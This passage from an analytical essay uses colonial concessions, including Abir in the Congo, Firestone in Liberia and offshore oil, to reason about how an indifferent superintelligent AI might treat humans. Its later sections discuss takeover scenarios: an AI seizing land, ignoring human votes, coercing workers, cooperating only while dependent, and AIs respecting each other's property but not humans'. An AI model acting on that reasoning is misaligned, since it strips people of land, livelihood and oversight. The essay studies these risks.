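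With the men away, fields went untended. Famine followed, and hungry people caught sleeping sickness and other diseases more easily. Historians estimate that about ten million people, half the population, died in the Congo between 1880 and 1920. That figure is uncertain and covers the whole territory, not only the Abir and Anversoise concessions, but those were among the worst places to live. The two companies left in 1906, when the vines were nearly exhausted and criticism in Europe was growing.

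### The Congo border study

Lowes and Montero used the same type of design as Méndez and Van Patten. Villages just inside a river basin were probably similar to villages just outside it before 1892, and Lowes and Montero found no important differences between the two groups in rainfall, soil, disease risk or the available records of precolonial society. They then used health and living-standards surveys from 2007 and 2014, a century after the companies had gone, to compare people on the two sides.

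Within 100 kilometers of the borders, people in the former concessions had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling than people just outside them, in a sample of 4,274 people who averaged 5.1 years. Their households scored about 26 percent lower on a measure of wealth based on possessions, and their children ranked almost nine percentiles lower in height for their age. The schooling estimate is imprecise because the people surveyed came from only 85 clusters of households. Given its standard error, the gap could plausibly be anywhere from about two months to more than two and a half years.

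Lowes and Montero also interviewed 520 people in Gemena, a town near the edge of the Anversoise concession whose residents trace their families to villages on both sides. In villages inside the former concessions, chiefs were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected, and they provided fewer services such as road maintenance. The companies had killed or replaced chiefs who resisted, and Lowes and Montero suspect that the compliant families installed in their place kept the position. People from those villages were more trusting and more willing to share income, perhaps because they had to rely on one another when their chiefs could not protect them.

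Rivers might matter for reasons unrelated to rubber. When Lowes and Montero repeated the comparison at the Congo's other major river basins, the effects were smaller in most of them, though not in all. The study would also overstate the harm that the companies did to those who stayed if the most capable families escaped across the border. Nobody recorded how many people fled during the rubber years, but Lowes and Montero calculate that such flight would have had to be very common to explain the whole gap. The study may also understate the harm. The villages outside the borders were still in Leopold's colony, so they are a poor guide to life without him, and a survey in 2007 cannot include people who died in 1900 or the children they would have had.

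### Why one study finds gains and the other harm

United Fruit had trouble keeping its workers. Its 1923 medical report cites a superintendent's estimate that laborers in one division stayed less than two months on average. Many of them could earn good money in the coffee harvest, and they left when they had saved a little. Two years later another company report recommended gardens, schools and entertainment for workers' families, on the grounds that the company had to "take an interest in our people" if it hoped to keep them. Spending on the camps rose in the mid-1920s, and by 1929 managers were reporting fewer labor shortages.

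Abir solved the same problem by making it dangerous to leave, so it had no reason to build a school. Its agents used the village censuses to track people, and chiefs were held responsible for the quotas of anyone who went missing.

Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten tested this explanation by looking at how close each United Fruit district was to good coffee land, where workers had better alternatives. Districts closer to coffee land had less poverty in 2000 and 2011. They call the exercise a "heroic calculation", and it is only suggestive, since places near coffee land may have prospered for other reasons. In their economic model of Costa Rica, the company raised national welfare by 2.9 percent, but an equally selfish company would have lowered it by 6 percent if workers had been half as mobile.

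The two crops also required different kinds of business. Growing bananas required railroads, drained land and a year-round workforce, and United Fruit operated in Costa Rica for 85 years. Collecting wild rubber required no training and hardly any equipment, and the rivers provided transport. Lowes and Montero add that the companies had a strong incentive to extract rubber quickly, because plantations in other countries were about to compete with them. An owner who expects the resource to be gone or worthless in fifteen years gains little from keeping the next generation healthy.

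So workers' mobility is probably not the whole explanation, and two cases are too few to separate its effect from those of the crop, the time horizon or the government. They do show that local people can do well or badly under a company that is indifferent to them. Neither company left its workers alone, and the workers who did well were those their company needed but could not hold by force.

### Distance from the enclave

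Both studies compare only people who lived near a border, so the best evidence about people who lived far away is the areas involved.

| Concession | Area granted or held | Area in use | Share of the country in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| D'Arcy and Anglo-Persian | 1.24 million km², 75% of Persia | About 500 km² in the early years | About 0.03% |
| United Fruit | About 8.5% of Costa Rica | Roughly 200 to 400 km² of farms around 1950 | Less than 1% |
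| Abir and Anversoise | About 140,000 km², 6% of the Congo | Much of the forest within reach of the villages | Up to 6% |

The Persian and Costa Rican figures support the claim that most people were left alone. A farmer in eastern Persia had no dealings with Anglo-Persian, and even from 1912 to 1931, when United Fruit's share of employment was higher, about 95 percent of Costa Rica's workers did not work for it. The company still affected these people through the national economy, since it accounted for 58 percent of the country's exports in 1950, but most families could go on living much as before.

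In the Congo, distance from Abir offered less protection. Various concessions eventually covered about 60 percent of the territory, and Leopold kept another large area for himself, so someone who lived far from one company was quite likely to live near another. Lowes and Montero find worse outcomes today in the concession areas as a whole, although that comparison is less reliable than the one at the Abir and Anversoise borders.

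If an AI could operate anywhere on the planet, everyone would be within its reach, but it might use only a small part of that area, as could happen with a concession. The world might then resemble Persia in 1910, with a few busy sites and a great many people who never saw them, but only if the things the AI wanted were concentrated in a few places, as oil was. If it wanted something spread thinly over the whole surface, as rubber was spread through the forest, everyone would live inside the area it used.

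The treatment of people inside the enclaves varied widely, mostly according to what work the company wanted from them. United Fruit housed and schooled people so that they would stay and pick bananas, while Abir took hostages to make villagers collect rubber. An unconstrained AI does not need human labor, so it would have neither United Fruit's reason to look after people nor Abir's reason to terrorize them. Humanity would be in the position of people living on land that a company wants, when the company has no use for their labor. These three concessions contained few such people, since Costa Rica's coast was nearly empty and the Congo companies wanted labor above all. The Bakhtiari herders at Masjed Soleiman come closer, though they lost only part of their pasture. Places that companies mined or cleared entirely are a better match.

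## Did needing local food, labor and security protect the hosts?

A company that needs local workers to harvest anything has a reason to keep them alive, and they can hurt it by refusing to work. But the company also has a reason to stop them from leaving. United Fruit responded to its shortage of workers partly by offering schools, while Abir took hostages. In Liberia, where the American tire company Firestone leased land for rubber in 1926, paid volunteers worked on the same plantations as men who had been forced to come.

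### Firestone in Liberia

The 1926 agreement let Firestone lease up to one million acres (about 4,000 square kilometers) for 99 years, at a rent of six cents an acre. One million acres was about 4 percent of Liberia and nearly 10 percent of its arable land, according to the history website Liberia Past and Present. Like the companies in Persia and Costa Rica, Firestone used far less than its contract allowed. By 1930 it had cleared 55,000 acres, about 0.2 percent of the country.

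The figure for cleared land comes from the League of Nations' *International Commission of Enquiry in Liberia* (1930). The Liberian government had invited the inquiry after American diplomats accused its officials of running something close to a slave trade. The League, the United States and Liberia each chose one of the three investigators.

Clearing the forest took as many as 18,000 workers at once, and a mature plantation needed about one man for every six acres. At that rate, the full million acres would have required about 167,000 men, and the government put the country's population at 2.5 million. The investigators did not think Firestone could ever plant that much at one time.

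Firestone depended much less on its neighbors for food. It imported rice in bulk and sold it to workers below the market price. A shilling, which was a day's wage, bought five pints, and the average worker bought ten pints a week. Because the rice came by ship, farmers near the plantation couldn't pressure the company by withholding their harvest. Government soldiers did rely on local rice, but villages were under orders to supply it, at 90 hampers a week in one district.

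Those soldiers belonged to the Liberian Frontier Force, which kept order in the interior. A loan that came with Firestone's lease put four US Army officers in charge of the force, according to The Nation's *Workers Organize at Firestone, Liberia's 'State Within a State'*.

### Recruitment through chiefs and officials

Firestone had a practical reason to want willing workers. A tapper slices a thin strip of bark from each tree to release latex, the milky sap that contains rubber. In Distillations' *The Human Price of American Rubber* (2023), the historian Gregg Mitman explains that a tree can yield for up to 25 years if the tapper is careful, but a cut more than a millimeter deep may damage it. An angry tapper could deprive the company of years of production. The Congo companies would lose less from such damage because they were using up wild vines anyway. In 1926 Firestone told the Liberian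 government that it needed "a permanent and contented labour force" and could get one only by hiring freely.

Liberian officials wanted the same men's labor. They made villagers build roads and barracks without pay, carry officials in hammocks and work on officials' private farms. An employer who paid wages threatened this arrangement. One district commissioner said that unless the government controlled hiring, so many men would go to the plantations that none would be left for government work.

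In 1926 the government therefore started a labor bureau that had existed only on paper since 1912. For each day worked by a man the government supplied, Firestone offered one cent to the government and half a cent each to the paramount chief and the local chief. The company paid these fees on top of wages. A chief earned more by sending more men, whether or not the men wanted to go.

Firestone's manager told the League of Nations investigators that only about 10 percent of its workers came through the bureau in 1927, and the arrangement ended after about four months. Control then passed to district officials, who made matters worse by demanding their own fees and turning back groups of men on their way to the plantation. In December 1929 one official sent word that he had 300 men who wanted to work for Firestone, but that he would send them to Fernando Po unless he personally received some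 money. Recruiters for that Spanish island, now Bioko in Equatorial Guinea, could earn a bonus of £10 per laborer, as much as a Firestone worker earned in 200 days.

At Kakata, the investigators questioned sixty men whom a chief had collected for Firestone. The men had not wanted to go, and they expected no pay. One who had worked there before said that Firestone paid him when he came on his own, but men sent by a chief got nothing. This puzzled the investigators, because the payrolls showed every worker receiving his wages in person. They eventually found that some early contractors, at least two of them influential members of the government, had not paid the men they supplied. A chief described another case in which 200 men went to Firestone to earn money for their section's taxes, and a senior official collected all of it before the chiefs arrived.

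### What the League inquiry concluded

The investigators found that high officials had forced people to work on private plantations. They described much of the recruitment for Fernando Po and French Gabon as "scarcely distinguishable from slave raiding and slave trading." The president and vice president of Liberia resigned.

They were milder on Firestone. They found no evidence that the company knowingly employed forced labor in 1930, though at times not all of its workers had been volunteers while the government controlled recruitment. They also found that its workers were free to quit.

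There are reasons to doubt the problem was so limited. One of the three investigators, former president Arthur Barclay, had been a lawyer for Firestone, according to Liberia Past and Present. The site also cites government figures that more than 8,500 of the company's roughly 10,000 workers had not come voluntarily, which is very hard to reconcile with the manager's 10 percent. Even a man who was free to quit might have had to go home to the chief who had sent him. The Nation, drawing on the historian Arthur Knoll, describes guards marching men hundreds of miles to the plantation without food. One manager recalled that twelve of the first 150 men he saw arrive died within a week. The recruitment system remained legal until 1962.

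Many of the people who suffered most never worked for Firestone. The company left them alone, but their own government demanded their labor. The investigators passed through abandoned villages whose residents had fled forced labor, and they heard of many more. Elsewhere, people spent so much of the year working on roads and officials' farms that they had no time to grow their own food.

Firestone's need for labor helped men who could reach the plantation, sell their own labor and keep their wages. One chief told the investigators, "We like to work for Mr. Firestone and any man who pays us," but added that the trouble was an official who came and took the money. When a chief or an official controlled the workers, he got most of the benefit.

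### The power to stop work

Workers who could strike still had trouble using that power to win better treatment. Firestone needed tappers, but it could replace any one of them. It paid them 18 cents a day until 1950, less than half of what unskilled laborers earned in much of colonial West Africa, as Mitman notes in Distillations. Each man had to tap about 300 trees a day. From 1946, if a tapper died in an accident that was not his fault, his family could receive 1,400 times his daily wage. That came to $252, or about four and a half years' pay.

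When rubber workers rioted at a plantation 50 miles from Monrovia in February 1950, the government declared a state of emergency and sent riflemen and machine-gun squads, according to The Press' *Emergency Declared in Liberia* (1950). A strike at Firestone in early 2006 went better for the workers. It stopped production completely, and the company asked the government to intervene, according to European Rubber Journal's *Strike halts Firestone's Liberia rubber plantation*. In 2007 police reportedly beat strikers protesting delays to a union election, but the workers got an independent union. Its first contract raised the daily wage by 26 percent, from $3.38 to $4.26.

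Firestone later fired half its workforce and rehired them as nonunion subcontractors. The union fought to bring them back into the union and won, as Jacobin's *Liberian Rubber Workers Triumphed Against Union Busting* (2026) recounts. The workers could win these gains because Firestone had no one else to tap the trees. But the gains came about eighty years after the lease. Until then, the company's dependence on its workers had done little for them beyond keeping them alive, and they were badly paid.

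### Offshore oil in Angola and Equatorial Guinea

Oil companies off the coast of Africa have needed local people far less. The anthropologist James Ferguson's *Seeing Like an Oil Company* (2005) describes an Angolan industry that produced about a million barrels a day, almost all of it offshore. The companies imported nearly all their equipment and materials, employed very few Angolans, and flew in skilled foreign crews on short contracts. Those crews lived at Malongo, a gated compound still surrounded by land mines from the civil war, and traveled to and from the airport by helicopter, bypassing the town outside.

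Ferguson contrasts this with the copper mines of Zambia, where companies built towns for about a hundred thousand workers. The miners eventually got schools, hospitals, cinemas and a union that the government could not ignore. Angola's oil companies had no comparable reason to provide any of this, and no reason to take hostages either. The government received about $5 billion a year from oil, but very little of it reached the wider society. Angola ranked 161st out of 173 countries on the United Nations human development index, which combines income, health and education. A war from 1975 to 2002 caused much of that poverty, so the oil companies can't be blamed for all of it.

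Equatorial Guinea is a similar case. *The Licit Life of Capitalism* (Appel, 2019) draws on fourteen months of fieldwork in and around the country's oil industry. Appel visited an offshore rig and a floating storage vessel that together handled 100,000 barrels a day. Every ten days a tanker collected a million barrels from the vessel, and the oil never had to come ashore.

Appel says that keeping the industry separate from local life took a lot of work, and that many of the managers she knew thought about it every day. According to *The Capitalism Effect*, a review of her book in Society and Space, she also argues that companies went offshore partly to avoid the political risks of belonging to the society on land. This is the best historical support for the idea that an indifferent AI would leave humans alone, because powerful companies wanted a resource, had almost no use for the local population,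 and chose to spend money on avoiding people. Most people in both countries could go on living without ever meeting an oil worker.

But Angola's oil was under the seabed, so the companies could take all they wanted without moving anyone. In Sudan, where the oil was on land, Ferguson reports that sellers advertised concessions on "uninhabited land" after paramilitaries had driven the residents away. Oil companies needed little local labor in either country, so the comparison suggests that people in Angola were safe from removal mainly because the oil was offshore.

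The companies also had to deal with the host government, because they needed it to sign the contracts. This was not much of an obstacle in Equatorial Guinea, where, by Appel's account, the regime of the mid-1990s was ready to accept almost any terms in return for support.

Even a company's wish to avoid people depended on what those people could do to it. Appel mentions pressure from environmental groups and Shell's troubles in neighboring Nigeria as part of the industry's situation at the time. A company avoids people who can sue it, embarrass it or damage its equipment. An AI that people could not hurt in any of these ways would gain little by avoiding them.

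### The trade argument

People might still be worth keeping around if an AI could always gain by trading with them. The usual argument for this relies on comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. Under this principle, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

Yudkowsky explains the principle with hot dogs in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website. Two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

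| | Hours for 10 hot dogs | Hours for 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. But in the time each country takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5. Sylvania therefore gives up fewer buns for each hot dog, and both countries gain if it sells hot dogs to Freedonia for between 1.5 and 2.25 buns each.

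Suppose Freedonia trades Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, or two buns per hot dog. Freedonia now spends 16 hours making 60 buns and 9 hours making 15 hot dogs, a total of 25 hours instead of the 26 it needed alone. Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, which takes 45 hours instead of 50.

Yudkowsky accepts all of this. He objects that the arithmetic assumes that both countries' workers continue to exist and that Freedonia can choose only between trading and not trading. In the example, trade saves Freedonia one hour. If Sylvania's land would save it two hours, and seizing the land took less than one hour, Freedonia would do better to seize it. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to horses, which people sent to glue factories when their work no longer paid for their hay.

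A rough calculation shows how a person could end up in the same position. Suppose someone lives on the food from 1,000 square meters of good farmland. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a figure of 10⁷ joules of sunlight per square meter per day, which comes to 10¹⁰ joules a day for the plot. Solar panels that converted a fifth of this would supply about 556 kilowatt-hours a day. Suppose also that a machine can do all of this person's work and draws one kilowatt around the clock, or 24 kilowatt-hours a day. The panels could then run about 23 such machines.

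The AI would then give the person at most 24 kilowatt-hours for a day's work, since the machine would use that much to do the same work. The land that feeds the person could power 23 such machines. Trade at a lower wage would leave both sides better off than no trade, as Ricardo's principle predicts, but the AI would gain far more by covering the field with solar panels.

The answer depends on the machine's power use, which is an invented number. If the machine needed more than about 23 kilowatts, the person would be the better use of the land. A human body uses only about 100 watts, but farming is inefficient, and less than a thousandth of the sunlight on this plot ends up powering the person. The calculation also leaves out the resources needed to make the panels and remove the person. An AI would use most of those resources only once and collect the electricity every day afterward.

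### Would an AI find people useful?

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would have almost no use for people. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that humans would only slow it down when it built a power plant or designed an experiment. They cite chess, where a human-AI team now does worse than the AI alone, and studies in which doctors using AI often diagnosed patients less accurately than the AI did by itself. They also don't expect an AI to value human advice for its variety, as some people hope, because it could design many different AI minds that would vary more than humans do and use less energy.

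The chess example does not refute the trade argument. Sylvania's bakers might well get in the way in a Freedonian kitchen, but Freedonia could still buy their hot dogs. Comparative advantage requires only that people can do some separate task, however slowly, and hand over the result. The trade argument fails because of the cost of the land and energy that people use while they do the task.

Economists who expect human work to keep its value have better arguments than the bare principle. They argue that AIs would have limited computing power too, and whatever an AI uses for bookkeeping is not available for research, so it may do better to leave the bookkeeping to people. They add that horses were a special case, because an engine could replace nearly everything a horse did, and a horse couldn't learn to use new tools. Workers have kept roughly half of national income for two centuries, even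 though machines took over most of the tasks that people did in 1800. Chess professionals still have jobs although any phone can beat them, and if people own the AIs, they can spend the profits on whatever else they prefer to get from other people.

This is a good argument against expecting mass unemployment, at least while people remain better than machines at some things, but it is much weaker against the atoms argument. Even if a task is worth leaving to people, it may pay them less than they need to live on, particularly if new machines keep getting cheaper. Chess professionals earn a living because human fans want to watch humans play, and an indifferent AI would not share that preference.

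Ownership could make up for low wages. In the farmland example, a person who owned the plot and could enforce that ownership might lease half of it for solar panels. The panels would produce about 278 kilowatt-hours a day, more than eleven times the most that the person's work could earn. People could live well on rent from things an AI wanted, even if it had no use for their labor. But nobody could make an unconstrained AI pay rent. People can withhold zinc in Thompson's model, but the owner could not withhold the land from such an AI.

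In late 2026, AI still needs people to mine and refine metals, run chip factories, and build and repair data centers and the power grids that supply them. An AI trying to keep running would have strong reasons to keep those people alive and at work, and they would have some power over it. It might also try to coerce them or pay others to do so, much as Liberian chiefs collected a fee for each man they sent. An unconstrained AI would no longer need any of this work.

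If an AI treated people well while it needed them, that would be poor evidence of how it would treat them later. Firestone's workforce fell from a peak of 18,000 to about 10,000 after it finished most of its early clearing and rubber prices collapsed. The men it no longer needed could go back to farming because they had never depended on the company for their land.

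## Who restrained and protected the companies, and who would do so for an AI?

Every company described so far worked under a contract with a government, and most could ask a second government for help if the first broke the contract. Governments also limited what the companies could do. The shah kept D'Arcy out of northern Persia because he feared Russia, and Costa Rica's legislature took disputed land away from United Fruit. If companies left people alone mainly because states deterred them from doing otherwise, an AI that no state could stop would need a different reason to leave people alone.

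### Guards, gunboats and rival empires

Legal title gives little protection unless someone will enforce it. The shah had only loose control over southwestern Persia, so in 1905 D'Arcy's agents made a separate deal with the Bakhtiari leaders, who supplied guards for £2,000 a year and a 3 percent stake. Britain sent a detachment of Indian cavalry to protect the drillers in 1907. In 1914 the British government bought a majority of Anglo-Persian's shares, largely because its navy was switching from coal to oil.

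Home governments could also use their navies directly. In December 1902 Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela over unpaid debts and damage to their citizens' property. The United States did not want European fleets in the Caribbean, and under American pressure the three countries agreed to arbitration about two months later.

Rival powers limited one another for their own reasons, and the host countries did not always benefit. In 1907 Britain and Russia settled their rivalry in Persia by dividing the country into a Russian zone, a British zone and a neutral zone, without consulting the Persian government.

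### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon explained why a contract that starts out favoring the company often doesn't stay that way. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) calls his account the best-known model of relations between multinational companies and host governments. Before a company builds anything, it can take its money elsewhere, so the host has to offer good terms. Afterward, the company can't move its wells and refineries, so the host can demand more.

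Suppose a mine costs $1 billion to build and then earns $200 million a year after running costs. The company won't build it for less than $120 million a year, so the most the host can ask for in advance is $80 million a year. Once the mine is open, the company can't get the $1 billion back. The company would rather keep $10 million a year than abandon the mine and get nothing, so the host can now take $190 million a year.

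A sensible host government might still take less, because other investors are watching and it may want them to fund a second mine. It may also need the company's engineers, ships and customers, and the company's home government may retaliate.

### Mexico in 1938 and Iran in 1951

Mexico's 1917 constitution declared that the oil underground belonged to the nation. Foreign companies had already been drilling in Mexico for years, and they spent the next two decades disputing how far the provision applied to them. In 1937 their workers went on strike, and a federal labor board ordered the companies to pay about 26 million more pesos a year in wages and benefits. The Supreme Court upheld the order on March 1, 1938. The companies would not accept it in full, and on March 18 President Lázaro Cárdenas expropriated them.

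The companies organized a boycott, and Britain protested so sharply that Mexico broke off diplomatic relations. The United States, whose companies had also lost their property, was the only power that could easily have invaded. But President Franklin Roosevelt had promised not to intervene in Latin America, and he wanted Mexico's friendship as war approached. His government accepted the expropriation on condition that Mexico paid compensation. In 1942 experts from the two countries set compensation for most of the American companies at about $24 million, far less than the companies had claimed.

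Iran had at least as strong a grievance. Between 1945 and 1950 the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, formerly Anglo-Persian, made about £250 million in profit and paid Iran about £90 million in royalties. Iran's parliament voted to nationalize the industry in March 1951, and Mohammad Mosaddegh, who had led the campaign for it, became prime minister the next month. The company could not move its refinery at Abadan, then the largest in the world. Britain drew up plans to seize the refinery, but the United States opposed using force, and the last British staff left in October.

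So far, events fit Vernon's model well. But the company and its allies still controlled the tankers and most of the buyers, and other oil companies could pump more in Kuwait, Iraq and Saudi Arabia. Iranian production fell from about 660,000 barrels a day in 1950 to about 20,000 in 1952. Britain also sued at the International Court of Justice, which ruled in July 1952 that it had no jurisdiction because the concession was a contract with a company, not a treaty between states. In August 1953 the American and British intelligence services helped Iranian officers and royalists overthrow Mosaddegh.

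Iran got better terms after the coup than it had under the old contract, though the government that had demanded them had been overthrown. Under a 1954 agreement, Iran remained the legal owner of its oil and received half the profits, while a consortium of foreign companies ran the industry. Anglo-Iranian had to settle for 40 percent of the consortium, and American companies took another 40 percent. Both countries could seize what foreign companies had already invested there, but whether they could keep it depended heavily on what the US government would tolerate.

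### A ruler who owned the companies

In the Congo Free State, Leopold II was both of Vernon's parties, as the ruler and as the main owner of the two largest rubber companies. Villagers had no government that would gain by pressuring the companies on their behalf, so any restraint had to come from abroad.

Around 1900 Edmund Morel, who worked for the Liverpool shipping line that served the Congo, noticed that its ships came back full of rubber and ivory but went out carrying mostly guns and ammunition, with few goods that could have paid for such cargoes. He concluded that the Congolese were being forced to work. In 1903 the British government sent its consul, Roger Casement, up the river to investigate, and his report the next year described killings, hostage-taking and mutilation. Morel then founded the Congo Reform Association. Missionaries supplied it with photographs, and Liverpool merchants,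 whom Leopold's monopolies had shut out of the trade, supported it. In 1905 a commission appointed by Leopold himself confirmed many of the charges.

Belgium annexed the colony in 1908. It took over the colony's debts and granted Leopold 50 million francs in gratitude for his sacrifices. Forced labor declined only gradually.

The campaign is good evidence that outsiders can restrain a ruler without using military force. But it took effect sixteen years after the concessions began, and by then the two big companies had left their nearly exhausted forests. It also relied on Leopold's need for other governments to recognize his claim to the Congo and on his heavy borrowing from Belgium. An unconstrained AI would need neither recognition nor loans. The reformers were people who cared what happened to strangers, and an AI could have no such public behind it.

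### From mineral rights to government

In October 1888 Lobengula, king of the Ndebele in what is now Zimbabwe, put his mark on a document granting agents of the mining magnate Cecil Rhodes exclusive rights to the minerals in his kingdom. In return they promised him £100 a month, 1,000 rifles, 100,000 cartridges and a steamboat. The missionary who interpreted said the agents also promised that no more than ten white men would come to dig. They left that promise out of the document, and its terms allowed them to do anything they thought necessary to get the minerals. Lobengula repudiated the grant within months and appealed to Queen Victoria.

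Britain chartered Rhodes's British South Africa Company anyway, in October 1889, with the power to make treaties and keep its own police. Portugal claimed part of the region, but Britain forced it to back down. In 1890 the company sent in about 200 settlers and several hundred police, who found much less gold than they had hoped. Three years later it went to war with Lobengula, offering each volunteer a large farm, and defeated his army with machine guns. The company governed Southern Rhodesia until 1923.

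Vernon's model depends on the host being able to seize what the company has built, so it doesn't apply when the company has the stronger army. Every fort and road such a company builds improves its position.

The same company lost to a better-armed neighbor. At the end of 1895, about 500 of its men rode into the Transvaal, a gold-rich republic run by descendants of Dutch settlers, hoping to join an uprising there. The uprising failed, and the republic's forces captured the raiders within days. Rhodes resigned as prime minister of the Cape Colony, and Britain took control of the company's armed police.

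### Did companies prefer not to rule?

Companies had good financial reasons to avoid governing. The British South Africa Company paid no dividend until 1924, after it had given up governing. Anglo-Persian and United Fruit did better by leaving courts, roads and most policing to others.

To extract resources without ruling, a company needed someone else to govern on terms it could accept. Where a host government would sign the contract and keep order, this was cheaper than ruling. Where the company found no such government, or one it could easily defeat, it sometimes ruled directly. The raid on the Transvaal suggests that Rhodes and his directors had no principled objection to taking more than minerals. So companies do seem to have preferred extraction without rule, but that preference depended on a system of states that made it cheaper.

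Much of the expense of ruling people is the pay of soldiers and officials, and an AI that could do their work with machines would avoid most of that expense. It would also have less reason to rule, since it would have no labor to recruit or discipline. It would still need people to stay off any land it wanted, but it would not have to govern them to achieve that.

### Towns that refused data centers

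Human governments can still refuse the companies that build AI. On November 3, 2026, ten US states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of the 41 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that voters were angry about utility bills and pollution, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds that they wanted local control.

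These towns didn't want the investment, so they did not have to wait for a developer to sink its capital. Texas may provide a more typical obsolescing bargain. Senator-elect James Talarico has called for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, which a research group projects will cost close to $3.3 billion. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium on construction until the legislature could meet, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Data centers already built in Texas cannot easily leave if the state ends the exemption.

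A town that refuses a project may only send it to another town. Still, the town has real power to refuse, because the developer needs permits, a connection to the electric grid, and workers, who won't break the law for it. If the developer built anyway, a court could order it to stop, and the police would enforce the order.

An unconstrained AI could ignore the same vote. It would have its own builders and power supply, and no police force could evict it. Its bargain with humans would also shift in the opposite direction from the bargain Vernon described. Each factory it built would make it less dependent on people, so humans would have the most bargaining power before construction started.

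### Relying on shared law

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should care less about whether future robots share their values than about whether robots and people live under the same law. He compared this to picking a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell and don't much mind what the locals believe, but they need the locals to respect a foreigner's savings. Hanson thought that if very capable robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with us, people could live comfortably on what they owned.

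An essay replying to him, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, objects that shared values would be much better than trade. It compares trading with the world economy to having a world economy that wanted above all to please you. This is a fair reason to try to build AIs that care about people, but it doesn't help with an indifferent AI, against which law might be the only protection left.

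In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026; first circulated in 2024) explain why an AI might obey such a law. They begin with a game in which humans and a fairly powerful AI each decide whether to attack the other. Higher numbers are better.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

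Humans and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000, when each could have had 3,000. A promise not to shut the AI down doesn't reliably solve this, because humans give something up by keeping it and the AI may expect them to break it later.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations can. No court could enforce a contract not to exterminate the other side, because none of the victims would be left to sue. But courts could enforce millions of small contracts, such as trading computing power for a new medicine. If each side expected this trade to be worth, say, 10,000 to it over the years, neither would give it up to gain 5,000 by a surprise attack.

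Peace still isn't guaranteed in this version of the game, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. Salib and Goldstein think that legal rights would help by signaling that humans intend to cooperate. Rights would also give AIs something to lose, so courts could fine an AI for buying weapons or improving itself without permission. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs rights to privacy, reproduction or self-improvement, which might let AIs become too powerful for the arrangement to hold. *Against Coercion* (2026) would go further in some respects, giving AIs inalienable ownership of their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computers they need. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* recommends property and contract rights mainly because they would make the economy more productive.

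How much protection this offers depends on how likely the AI is to lose a war and how much the war would destroy. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war destroys 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning what remains. Each side can expect 40 percent from war, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than that. If instead the AI would win 99 times out of 100 and the war would destroy only 1 percent, the AI could expect about 98 percent from fighting, and humans could bargain for at most about 2 percent. If the AI were certain to win and the war would destroy nothing, humans could not bargain for any share.

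Salib and Goldstein accept this. If the first AIs to be considered for rights are already that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." They also concede that trade fails if energy is what limits the AI, because the humans it might hire use energy too. They suggest that humans could keep war unattractive to an AI by preparing to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. That could deter an AI that depended on those factories, but an unconstrained AI might have its own.

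They also consider the objection that law merely reflects who has power, and reply that companies, judges and police do follow written law. That is true of the towns that voted on data centers. But in Iran's dispute with Britain, the international court's ruling left the nationalization in place, and about a year later Britain, the stronger side, got much of what it wanted by other means.

### Would rival AIs protect us?

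If humans could not enforce the law against an AI, other AIs might. *Against Coercion* argues that AIs would want a legal order partly for protection against each other. Guive Assadi similarly argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs would keep a property system that includes humans if replacing it would do them more harm than good. An AI that saw other AIs rob humans might fear being robbed next.

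Assadi acknowledges that this fails if a single AI quickly outgrows everyone else, since no other agents would be left to learn from the robbery. He considers two further alternatives to today's property rights: limiting them to AIs, or to agents with superhuman powers of coordination. Either could protect the strong from one another without protecting humans.

The colonial record makes it a serious worry that AIs might respect one another's property but not humans'. Investors in London did not conclude from Lobengula's defeat that their own houses were at risk, because they understood that different rules applied to European property. AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, discusses a similar case, the British settlers and the Tasmanians. A rule that AIs may rob humans threatens no AI, whereas a rule that the strong may rob the weak threatens every AI except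 the strongest.

Rival AIs would be most useful to humans if the line between human and AI property were hard to draw, for example if both owned shares in the same companies. Otherwise, their rivalry could end as it did in Persia in 1907, when the rival powers divided the country between themselves.

### Losing land without a crime

Even a law that everyone obeyed might not keep people on their land. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AIs could outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials without any attack or conspiracy. The economy would grow, but necessities could become too expensive for many people.

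If the person in the earlier farmland example rented the plot, an AI could outbid them for the lease, because solar panels would earn far more from the land than the person could by farming it. The landlord would profit, and nobody would have broken a contract. Hanson's retirees would be safer because they own assets, but savings held in cash would buy less and less food if land and electricity kept getting more expensive. Many people also have little or no land, shares or savings.

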